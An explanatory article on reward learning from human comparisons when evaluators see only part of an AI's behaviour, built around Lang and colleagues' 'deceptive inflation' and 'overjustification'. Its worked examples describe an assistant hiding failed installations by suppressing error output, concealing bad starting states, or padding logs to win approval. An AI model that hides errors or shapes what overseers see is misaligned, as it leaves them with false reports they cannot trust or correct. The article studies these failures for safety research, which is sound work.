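# Modelling Human Beliefs to Infer the True Reward from Human Feedback

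## How a reward function is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks whose goal nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare examples of what the system did, a learning program estimates from their choices how much they value different outcomes, and further training steers the system towards outcomes with a high estimated value. ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude were all trained with some version of this method. Earlier theory assumed that the people judging could see everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when people see only part of it.

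Lang and colleagues begin with an example in which an assistant installs software on a user's machine. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's package for running general computations on the card. The evaluator, the person whose feedback trains the assistant, reads only the log file. In one run, the CUDA installation fails and the log contains an error message. In another, it also fails, but the assistant has added 2>/dev/null to its command, which discards error messages, so the log shows only that the drivers were installed successfully. The second log looks better to the evaluator because the assistant may never have tried to install CUDA, which would be fine. She therefore picks the run with the hidden error, though she would prefer the other if she knew what had happened, and the training rewards the assistant for hiding the error.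 They call this failure deceptive inflation and pair it with overjustification, in which an AI gives up real value in order to look good.

The evaluator's choice is a bad guide to what the assistant did, but it is still decent evidence about what she wants, provided one knows what she thought she was looking at. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an older experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. If the learning program took into account that they believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could attribute their approval to grasping and encourage that from then on. To determine whether a learner can use an evaluator's beliefs to work out what she wants, one first needs to know how learning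 from comparisons works when the evaluator sees everything.

### States, rewards and returns

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "drivers installed, CUDA not yet attempted". An *action* is something the AI does in a state, after which the environment moves to a new state, sometimes by chance. A *policy* is the rule the AI uses to choose its actions. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states that occurred, whether or not the evaluator saw it. The symbol s stands for a trajectory, and its states in order are s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T.

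The *reward* R is the value of a single state, and the *return* G is the value of a whole trajectory. Standard theory connects the two by addition:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

or, more briefly, G(s) = Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ). The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later states count for less. Suppose the starting state is worth 0, having the drivers is worth 1 and having a working CUDA is worth 10. A trajectory through these three states has a return of 0 + 1 + 10 = 11 if γ is 1. If γ is 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.

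That the value of a course of events is a sum over its moments is a real assumption about people, and a disputable one. Lang and Forré treat it as a special case of a more general theory, while Lang and colleagues build it in. In the installation example they set γ to 1, use the rewards just given, and put a failed CUDA installation at −5. A failure with a hidden error costs an additional r, for the evaluator's dislike of being kept in the dark. With r = 1 the returns are these:

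| What happened | Return |
|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| Stopped after the drivers | 1 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 |

Because chance affects which trajectory a policy produces, a policy is judged by its expected return, the average return over its possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. If CUDA installs correctly half the time, attempting it with normal logging has an expected return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. The expected return is 3 for attempting it with error messages suppressed and 1 for stopping after the drivers. The best policy is therefore to attempt the installation with normal logging.

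### Fitting rewards to choices

Nobody hands the learner that table. It has to reconstruct the values from choices, and for this it needs an assumption about how values produce choices. The usual one is

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

where P(s ≻ s′) is the probability that the evaluator prefers trajectory s to trajectory s′, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two trajectories of equal return give 50%. The larger the gap, the more reliably the evaluator picks the better one. The positive number β sets how reliably: for a gap of 5 points, the better option wins 51% of the time if β is 0.01, 73% if β is 0.2 and more than 99% if β is 1. A person who chooses like this is *Boltzmann-rational*. Real people depart from the formula in several ways, which matters a good deal for what follows from it.

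The formula comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks and compared the formula to Elo ratings in chess. Just as a difference in Elo points predicts how often one player beats another, a difference in total reward predicts how often a person chooses one piece of behaviour over another.

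The system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which was tested on simulated robots and Atari games, runs three processes at once. The policy acts and produces trajectories. The program cuts pairs of clips from these, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair. A neural network called the *reward model*, which assigns a number to each step, is trained to fit the answers so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and between half an hour and five hours for a whole task. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

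To fit the reward model, the program adds up the rewards in each clip and puts the two sums into the choice formula, which gives a predicted probability for the person's answer. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A ‌probability of 73% gives a penalty of about 0.3, and 12% gives about 2.1. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the sum of these penalties, called the cross-entropy loss. Christiano and colleagues also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. They do this because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, which the formula alone doesn't allow for.

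*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this choice model the prevalent approach, and it is still in use. *PrefMoE* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026) both sum rewards over a segment of behaviour, apply the Bradley–Terry model and minimise the same loss. The survey also points out an assumption that practitioners tend to make without comment, which is that the policy that is best for the learned reward is also best for the true reward it stands in for. The method is only worth using if this assumption holds.

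### Why full observation is enough

For an evaluator who sees everything and chooses by the formula, that assumption is provable. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so one can run it backwards:

G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) × ln( P / (1 − P) )

with P short for P(s ≻ s′). Take an evaluator with β = 0.2 who compares three of the trajectories in the table many times over. She prefers the successful installation to stopping early in 88.1% of comparisons. The logarithm of 0.881/0.119 is 2, and dividing by 0.2 gives a difference in return of 10. She prefers stopping early to the visible failure in 73.1% of comparisons, which gives a difference of 5. From these two numbers the learner can predict that success beats visible failure by 15 points, and hence in 95.3% of comparisons, and can check the prediction against her answers.

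The learner cannot determine the zero point of the reward function. If it sets the visible failure at 0, early stopping comes out at 5 and success at 15, each 4 points above its true value. The ranking of policies doesn't change, because every policy's expected return also rises by 4 points. Trying with normal logging goes from 3.5 to 7.5, trying with suppressed errors from 3 to 7, and stopping from 1 to 5. A wrong guess about β is also harmless here. A learner that assumes β = 1 for this evaluator will infer every difference to be a fifth of its true size, but will still pick the same policy.

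Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the choice probabilities for all pairs of possible trajectories determine the return function up to an additive constant, and therefore determine which policies are best. Lang and colleagues take this general result as their starting point (their Proposition 3.1).

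The proof needs the evaluator to make mistakes. Someone who always picks the better trajectory reveals only the order of the returns, not the distances between them, and the order alone isn't enough to choose between actions when outcomes are uncertain. If success were worth 2 instead of 11, it would still rank above stopping, and stopping above failure, but an attempt with even odds would have an expected return of −1, so the assistant should leave CUDA alone. An evaluator who never errs would give the same answers in both cases. If she errs more often when the options are close, the frequency of her errors reveals the distances.

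Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise and on unlimited data. The inversion formula shows why the amount of data matters. With β = 0.2, a preference of 99% implies a reward gap of 23 points, and one of 99.9% implies a gap of about 35. Telling those two frequencies apart takes many comparisons. The theorem describes the most anyone could learn from this kind of feedback, and a real data set will contain less.

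### Rewards that stay undetermined

Knowing the return of every trajectory does not always determine the reward of every state. Lang and colleagues give a minimal example in which every trajectory starts in state a, moves to state b and ends. Let the discount factor γ be 0.5. If the reward is 2 in a and 4 in b, the return is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If the reward is 3 in a and 2 in b, the return is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Comparing trajectories therefore cannot distinguish the two reward functions.

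The AI cannot visit a without going on to b, so its choices depend only on the combined reward of a and b, not on how that reward is divided between them.

Larger environments allow a similar reshuffling, known as *potential shaping*, when rewards depend on the step from one state to the next. It assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), with zero for end states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. In a trajectory's discounted return, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If all possible starting states have the same Φ, every return shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

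This reassurance applies only to the environment in which the learning took place. In a new environment where the AI could reach either a or b without the other, the original reward function would favour b and the altered one would favour a. Skalse and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions about which ambiguities are tolerable to a fixed environment, and warn that less ambiguity may be tolerable in a different one.

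### What the evaluator sees

Everything so far has the evaluator comparing trajectories. In the installation example she compares log files. Call what she sees the *observation*, o. Several trajectories can lie behind the same observation, and Lang and colleagues model her as spreading her belief over them: for each o she assigns a probability B(s | o) to each trajectory s. Collected in a table, with a row for every observation and a column for every trajectory, these numbers form the *belief matrix* B. For an evaluator who considers hiding and stopping equally likely when she reads a clean log, the part that matters here looks like this:

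| Log | Stopped after drivers | CUDA failed, error hidden | CUDA failed, error logged | CUDA installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, nothing more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drivers and CUDA installed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full matrix for the example has a row for each of the five logs and a column for each of the eight trajectories. The only constraint is that each row adds up to 1, so the matrix can represent the beliefs of an evaluator who carefully applies Bayesian updating to a prior view of how such assistants behave, or of one who is gullible. Full observation is the special case in which each row has a single 1, in the column of the trajectory that really happened.

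She then values an observation at the average return of the trajectories she thinks may have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and chooses between observations by the same sigmoid formula as before. This model is stylised, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody forms probabilities over entire sequences of machine states, but it accounts for the opening case. The clean log is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 to her, and the log with the error is worth −4. With β at 0.2, she prefers the clean log in 60% of comparisons. If she had seen both runs in full, she would have chosen the run with the hidden error in only 45%.

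## What standard reward learning infers when the evaluator sees only part

An ordinary reward learner receives the full trajectories of two runs and the evaluator's choice between them. It doesn't use the log files, and it assumes that she saw the full trajectories too. A learner that assumes this is called a *naive learner*. In the installation example, the evaluator picks the run with the hidden error over the run with the visible one in 60% of comparisons. Applying the inversion formula to that frequency with β at 0.2, the naive learner infers that hiding the error makes a run 2 points better, when it actually makes the run 1 point worse.

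### The apparent return

The same inversion works for every pair of trajectories, so one can calculate exactly what the naive learner ends up with. Suppose each state always produces the same observation, so that a trajectory s leads to exactly one observation, O(s). One can then write the value that the evaluator gives to an observation o as

(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

This is the row of the belief matrix for o, multiplied entry by entry with the list of returns and added up. Her choices then follow

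P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β((B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(s′))))

The naive learner tries to explain the same choices with some return function Ĝ of its own, using the formula for full observation:

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(Ĝ(s) − Ĝ(s′)))

Both formulas can give the same probabilities only if the differences inside them are equal. Hold s′ fixed and let s vary, and Ĝ(s) must equal (B·G)(O(s)) plus a constant. With unlimited data the naive learner therefore arrives, up to that constant, at

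G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

This is the *apparent return*, the return the evaluator expects after seeing the observation that s produces.

Two trajectories with the same log have the same apparent return. The naive learner therefore infers that the evaluator doesn't care whether the assistant stopped after installing the drivers or failed to install CUDA and hid the error. With r at 1, she would score those two runs 6 points apart if she could see them.

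Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average apparent return. Write π for a policy, J(π) for its true expected return and J_obs(π) for its average apparent return. Both are weighted sums of the same true values:

J(π) = Σₛ P^π(s) G(s)

J_obs(π) = Σₛ B^π(s) G(s)

P^π(s) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory s. B^π(s) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to s, averaged over the observations the policy gives her. Both sums use the evaluator's true values and differ only in these weights, so training improves what she believes happened, and improves what actually happened only to the extent that the two are correlated.

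The derivation requires observations to be deterministic. If one state can produce several observations by chance, the choice probability becomes an average of several sigmoid values, which the logarithm no longer inverts. The learner must also be able to assign any return to any trajectory. Many learners instead compute returns by adding up a reward for each state, and G_obs need not be such a sum even when G is.

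Skipping the reward model does not help. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method for training language models on comparisons, adjusts the policy directly until it predicts the evaluator's choices. It does so by treating λ ln(π(s)/π₀(s)) as the score of an answer s, where π₀ is the policy before training and λ is a positive number that controls how far the new policy may move away from it. DPO puts the difference between two such scores into the same sigmoid and minimises the same loss. If the choices come from an evaluator who sees only O(s), the best fit is

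λ ln(π(s)/π₀(s)) = βG_obs(s) + a constant

and π(s) is proportional to π₀(s) × exp(βG_obs(s)/λ). An answer becomes more likely the better it looks. The mistake sits in the assumption about what she saw, and DPO shares that assumption.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The problem disappears for an evaluator who knows exactly which policy produced the runs, knows the probability of every step in the environment, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs(π) = J(π) in this case.

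Suppressed errors don't always bias the average return, as shown by a policy that installs the drivers and then tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the policy stops, and if it lands tails, the policy tries to install CUDA with error messages suppressed, which works half the time. Out of 100 runs, 50 stop, 25 succeed and 25 fail silently. With r at 1, these outcomes are worth 1, 11 and −5 respectively. The 75 runs without a CUDA installation all leave the same clean log, and the evaluator knows that a third of them are hidden failures. She therefore values a clean log at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−5) = −1, which is 2 points too low for the runs that stopped and 4 points too high for the silent failures. Twice as many runs stop as fail silently, so the errors cancel, and the average apparent return of 0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × (−1) = 2 equals the true average.

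This happens for every policy because correct posterior beliefs, averaged over the observations a policy produces, give each trajectory the same probability as the policy does, so B^π and P^π are equal. Such an evaluator wouldn't need to observe anything, since she could calculate the policy's expected return and answer accordingly.

Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic. The evaluator's beliefs would have to change with the policy. The clean log should be worth 1 to her if the policy always stops after the drivers, and −5 if it always suppresses errors. But the policy keeps changing during training, and someone who always knew exactly how it behaved would have little need to read the logs. From here on the belief matrix is fixed, so she judges a log the same way whichever policy produced it.

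### Overestimation and underestimation

With fixed beliefs, a trajectory can look better or worse than it is. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which it looks better, and the *underestimation error* the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A trajectory can't have both an overestimation error and an underestimation error above zero. The evaluator who thinks stopping and hiding are equally likely values the clean log at −2. A hidden failure is actually worth −5, so its overestimation error is 3. Stopping after the drivers is actually worth 1, so its underestimation error is 3.

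Averaging the errors over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the policy's errors, Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). If the task is to answer questions, with right answers worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects each answer, Ē⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and Ē⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. Researchers have counted such mistakes in experiments with language models.

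### The two failures

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to the reference if

Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) ≥ J_obs(π_ref)

The evaluator overestimates it more, and it looks at least as good to her.

A policy shows *overjustification* relative to the reference if

Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

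The evaluator underestimates it less, and it is really worse.

An agent can engage in deceptive inflation by doing something unwanted out of sight to get a visible reward later. For example, it might manipulate experimental data and then report positive results. It can also create blind spots for the evaluator, for instance by turning a camera away or changing what gets logged.

Overjustification is named after a psychological effect in which people come to depend on outside rewards to keep working at something. An agent that overjustifies might choose a less effective action because the evaluator can see it better, or spend time and attention telling her things she didn't need to know. Reducing her underestimation is good in itself because it gives her a more accurate picture, so the definition counts the reduction as a failure only when true return also falls.

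The word "deceptive" implies no intention here, and the effect on the evaluator is the same with or without it. Lang and colleagues take an existing definition of deception, systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and make it calculable. The average overestimation represents the false beliefs, and J_obs represents the outcome. A policy can satisfy both conditions without representing the evaluator's beliefs or even the evaluator's existence. Even if the installation assistant were a table with one action per state, training would push it towards the action that suppresses errors if that action earned the higher apparent return.

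The agent can also learn to hide a bad state that it did not cause. In one of the paper's abstract examples, a run starts by chance in state a or state b, which look the same to the evaluator, and ends in state c, which she can recognise. From a, the agent can go straight to c or pass through b first. Suppose a is worth −10, b is worth 1 and c is worth 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Passing through b is then the right choice, because it adds 0.9. But only a run that began in a can contain two unrecognisable steps, so the detour reveals the bad start, and the evaluator correctly values the run at −9.1. If the agent goes straight to c, she cannot tell whether the run began in a or b. If she thinks both equally likely, she values it at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5. Naive training therefore produces an agent that gives up 0.9 points to conceal its bad luck. If the values of a and b have the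 opposite signs, it produces an agent that loses 0.9 points by passing through b to prove its good luck.

### Why a suboptimal result must show at least one

By Theorem 4.5 of the paper, when observations are deterministic, deceptive inflation and overjustification cover every way in which partial observation can lead the naive learner to a worse policy. Let π*_obs be a policy that maximizes J_obs, which the naive learner is trained to maximize, and let π* be a policy that maximizes J. If π*_obs does not also maximize J, then it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

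The proof takes a few lines. For every trajectory,

E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s)

since the error that isn't zero is exactly the gap between apparent and true return. Averaging over the trajectories of a policy gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

π*_obs looks at least as good as π*, since no policy has a higher J_obs, but by assumption it is actually worse. The gap J_obs − J is therefore larger for π*_obs than for π*, so Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger too. This requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. If Ē⁺ is higher, π*_obs looks at least as good as π* while the evaluator overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation. If Ē⁻ is lower, π*_obs is worse than π* while the evaluator underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

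The argument holds regardless of where the evaluator's beliefs come from, and whether the evaluator is careful or gullible. It applies to any pair of policies where one looks at least as good as the other but is actually worse.

The theorem doesn't let us identify bad policies just by checking whether the evaluator overrates them. Lang and colleagues construct small examples in which a policy is misleading or suboptimal but not both. Suppose an agent can aim for one of four outcomes. Outcomes a and b produce one log, c and d produce another, and the evaluator thinks each outcome equally likely. Let a be worth 10, b −100, c 6 and d 4, and let an attempt at d carry a small risk of ending in b. The evaluator values the first log at about −45 and the second at about 5, so the naive learner's policy aims for c, which avoids the risk of producing the first log. She underrates c by about 1 point,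 yet c is 4 points worse than a. Aiming for c instead of a is overjustification, because it reduces her underestimation from about 55 to about 1.

The reverse also occurs. Suppose a is worth 10, b 8, c 1 and d 0, and most attempts at a end in d. Outcomes a and b produce the same log, which the evaluator values at about 9. The naive learner's policy aims for b because b is the reliable way to produce that log. The evaluator overrates b by about a point, but b is still the best choice.

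In general, the evaluator can't prevent this by answering differently, for instance by punishing suspicious logs on principle. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between a, b and c, and the evaluator cannot tell b from c. c is worth 10, a is worth 0 and b is worth −10, and one attempt in ten at c ends in a instead. The agent should choose c. But if her answers favour the log that b and c share, the agent will choose b, because b produces that log every time and c only nine times in ten. If her answers favour the log of a, the agent will choose a. No pattern of answers makes c the unique best choice for a learner that assumes she sees everything, so a remedy has to change either the learner or what she sees.

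### Hiding a failed installation

The installation example shows both failures in one environment, depending on how likely the installation is to work and how suspicious the evaluator is. As a reminder, the rewards of its states are:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 |
| Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA installed, with normal logging or with errors suppressed | 10 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −5 |
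| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 − r |
| End | 0 |

The penalty r is zero or more. Every trajectory has four states, with the end state repeated if the assistant stops early. At the start, the assistant can install the drivers, try CUDA immediately, or stop. CUDA succeeds with probability p if the drivers are installed and always fails otherwise.

Let p_H be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden CUDA failure when the log shows only that the drivers were installed. Lang and colleagues assume for simplicity that she is equally suspicious of an empty log, and that she only believes in trajectories that could have produced the log in front of her. The returns are then as follows:

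| What happened | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at once | 0 | −p_H(5 + r) |
| CUDA tried without drivers, error hidden | −5 − r | −p_H(5 + r) |
| CUDA tried without drivers, error logged | −5 | −5 |
| Stopped after drivers | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error hidden | −4 − r | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | −4 |
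| Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

The last row covers two trajectories because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The evaluator cannot tell them apart, but this does no harm because they are worth the same.

Whether hiding pays depends on two rows of the table. If CUDA fails, the assistant ends up with an apparent return of 1 − p_H(5 + r) when it suppressed errors and −4 when it did not. Hiding looks better if

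p_H < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the evaluator sees a clean log and thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below this threshold, she trains the assistant to hide its failures. The threshold falls as she dislikes hiding more, reaching 0.5 at r = 5, because the same level of suspicion then lowers the value of a clean log by more.

What the assistant should do depends on p. Trying CUDA with normal logging has a true expected return of 11 − 15(1 − p), against 1 for stopping after the drivers, so trying is right when p is above 1/3. For r = 1, the following table gives the expected returns of the three policies that matter, at two success probabilities and two levels of suspicion:

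| p | Policy after installing the drivers | True | Apparent, p_H = 0.5 | Apparent, p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Try CUDA, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | Try CUDA, errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 0.1 | Try CUDA, normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | Try CUDA, errors suppressed | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |
| 0.1 | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

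When p = 0.5, the assistant should try with normal logging. But if suspicion is 0.5, suppressing errors looks best. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5 compared with none for the honest policy. If suspicion is 0.9, the honest policy looks best, so naive training produces the right policy.

The loss here is only half a point, and it would be zero at r = 0, where the evaluator doesn't mind hidden errors and both policies serve her equally well. Suppressing errors would still look better to her, and she would still overestimate it more than the other policy, so it would still meet the definition of deceptive inflation, which does not require the policy to be worse.

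At p = 0.1 the installation isn't worth trying, and the assistant should stop after the drivers. Naive training never produces that policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. Trying with errors suppressed leaves either the same clean log as stopping or a log showing a successful CUDA installation, which is the best possible log. Its apparent return is therefore higher than that of stopping by p(10 + p_H(5 + r)), which is positive for any p > 0.

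With suspicion at 0.5, naive training again produces the assistant that suppresses errors, whose true expected return is −3.4, compared with 1 for stopping. Relative to stopping, this policy shows deceptive inflation, because its overestimation error rises from 0 to 2.7 and it looks better to the evaluator. It also shows overjustification, because its underestimation error falls from 3 to 0 and it is actually worse. Both policies satisfy the identity from the proof, that overestimation error minus underestimation error equals apparent return minus true return: 2.7 − 0 = −0.7 − (−3.4) for suppressing errors, and 0 − 3 = −2 − 1 for stopping.

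With suspicion at 0.9, the assistant tries CUDA with normal logging, although nine attempts in ten will fail. The evaluator never overestimates this policy, so it isn't deceptive inflation. But she is so suspicious of a clean log that stopping, the right choice, looks worse to her than a visible failure. The assistant therefore makes a bad attempt openly to show that it hasn't hidden one. This lowers true return by 3.5 points and reduces her underestimation from 5.4 to 0. More suspicion fixed the problem at p = 0.5, but here it only replaces one bad policy with another.

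### Paying for proof

In the companion example, a lack of output in the log is a good sign. The assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. The default command for NumPy logs only errors. A verbose version also logs success, but the evaluator would rather not have the extra output.

The reward is 0 in the start and end states, 5 when NumPy is installed quietly, 5 − r when it is installed verbosely (with r now above zero), and −1 when an installation fails. The reward for Python is the same in all the comparisons below and cancels out, so we set it to 1, the same as the reward for the drivers. As before, γ is 1, trajectories have four states, and trying to install NumPy without Python always fails. Once Python is installed, NumPy installs successfully with probability p.

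If the log shows only Python being installed, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may also have installed NumPy without logging it. Let p_D be the evaluator's optimism, the probability she gives to the unlogged NumPy installation.

| What happened after Python | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1 | 1 + 5p_D |
| NumPy installed quietly | 6 | 1 + 5p_D |
| NumPy installed verbosely | 6 − r | 6 − r |
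| NumPy failed | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should try the quiet installation when 6p > 1, that is, when p > 1/6, but naive training never teaches it to. A successful quiet installation leaves the same log as stopping, and a failed one leaves an error, so stopping looks better to the evaluator unless success is certain.

That leaves stopping, with an apparent return of 1 + 5p_D, and the verbose installation, with an average of p(6 − r). They are equal at

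p_D = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5

For p = 0.5 and r = 1, the optimism threshold is 0.3. An evaluator more optimistic than that trains the assistant to skip NumPy, and a less optimistic one trains it to install NumPy verbosely.

If her optimism is 0.9, stopping has an apparent return of 5.5 and a true return of 1. The assistant gets credit for an installation it never attempted, without risking a visible error. This is deceptive inflation, because the overestimation error is 4.5, compared with 0 for the quiet installation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the underestimation error is 0, compared with 0.25 for the quiet installation. The name fits badly, since the assistant isn't justifying anything. But the definition compares only averages, so it also covers policies that reduce underestimation by doing less of the good she might overlook.

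At an optimism of 0.1, the name fits well. The verbose installation has an expected return of 2.5, both true and apparent, while the quiet one has a true expected return of 3. The assistant gives up 0.5 in true expected return to prove to the evaluator that it installed NumPy, though she didn't want the proof. Her underestimation falls from 2.25 to 0, and she doesn't overestimate anything.

Whether the assistant uses verbose logs to prove that the installation worked depends on how reliable the installation is. At p = 0.9 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.7, so the assistant produces verbose logs even for an evaluator who thinks a quiet installation is more likely than not. If r is above 4 at p = 0.5, the threshold drops below zero and the assistant skips the installation however optimistic the evaluator is.

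### Simulating the thresholds

The thresholds assume a learner that can assign any return to any trajectory. Lang and colleagues simulated a more ordinary learner, which has one adjustable reward per state and adds up these rewards to get a trajectory's return. They gave it every pair of distinct trajectories, 28 pairs in the CUDA example, and the exact probability that a simulated evaluator would choose each of the two logs. The learner fitted its rewards to these probabilities by logistic regression, and a standard planning algorithm then calculated the best policy for the fitted rewards. They held p at 0.5 and varied the penalty r and the evaluator's beliefs.

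In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched from suppressing errors to logging normally exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the prediction held in all but four cases.

The difference probably arises because the learner adds up state rewards. In the CUDA example, a logged failure looks 5 − p_H(5 + r) points worse than stopping, both before and after the drivers are installed. One reward for the failure state can express that, and a sum of state rewards reproduces every apparent return in the example. In the NumPy example, a failure looks 1 point worse than stopping before Python is installed, but 1 + 5p_D points worse afterward, because stopping there gets credit for a possible quiet installation. The learner has only one number for the failure state and can't match both, so it fits a compromise value, which can reverse the decision near the threshold.

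The simulations involved no human participants, and the learner received exact probabilities instead of the limited number of noisy answers a real learner would have. The simulations therefore check the calculation and show that both failures still occur when the learner assumes additive rewards. They can't show how often real evaluators hold beliefs on the wrong side of a threshold.

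## When people do not judge by adding up rewards

When a log fits two different runs, the evaluator values it at an average over both. A belief-aware learner, which has the evaluator's belief matrix built in, works out the value of each run by assuming that returns are sums of state rewards. This lets it use what her other choices show about the same states. No learner needs this assumption if she sees everything, but the correction for her beliefs can depend on it when she sees only part of a run.

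### The case for sums

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

They consider preferences between lotteries over histories, a history being a sequence of observations and actions. Four of their axioms are standard in decision theory:

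- Completeness: she can rank any two lotteries or call them equally good.
- Transitivity: her rankings never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two lotteries doesn't change which one she prefers.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person acts as if each history h had a value u(h) and she wanted the highest average value. This u is a return function, but it need not be a sum of rewards.

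The sum comes from a fifth axiom, which is easiest to state without discounting. Take a step t and two histories, h₁ and h₂. One coin toss yields either t followed by h₁, or h₂ alone. Another yields either t followed by h₂, or h₁ alone. Since t occurs half the time in both, she should be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold exactly when

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

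where t·h is step t followed by history h, and γ(t) is a discount that may depend on the step. A step then contributes the same reward whatever comes after it.

Anyone who doubts the reward hypothesis can say which axiom they doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means ruling out goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale. Bowling and colleagues show that someone who wants the highest payoff subject to a minimum average level of something else, such as safety, can violate independence and continuity. Someone who violates these axioms isn't maximising the average of any return function, so a better belief matrix won't help. Someone who violates only the fifth axiom has a return for every trajectory, but that return isn't a sum of rewards.

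### Order, peaks and moods

Even a simple preference can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a reader wants two examples in a text, one from medicine and one from law, in either order. Medicine–law and law–medicine are both good, while medicine–medicine and law–law are both bad. If each example earned a reward that depended only on its topic and position, the two good texts together would earn exactly as much as the two bad ones, because they use the same four rewards. The good texts therefore can't both earn more than both bad ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) contains a counterexample of this form, with an agent that should act differently in two states, and Bowling and colleagues trace it to the fifth axiom. The 2021 paper also gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether rewards can express a given task, but the algorithm needs a description of the task, which is what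 reward learning is meant to find.

Wanting a predictable total has a similar effect. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the agent dislikes variance enough, it should pick the number it didn't get, so that the total is always 1. Its best choice therefore depends on the first reward.

People may also judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, which psychologists call the peak–end rule. Suppose someone scores an episode by averaging its worst moment and its last. An episode with a single moment at −8 scores −8. Adding a milder moment at −4 to the end raises the score to −6, even though the sum falls to −12. Adding the same moment to an episode with a single moment at 0 lowers the score from 0 to −4. Adding up fixed rewards cannot reproduce both changes, because the reward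 for the added moment would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

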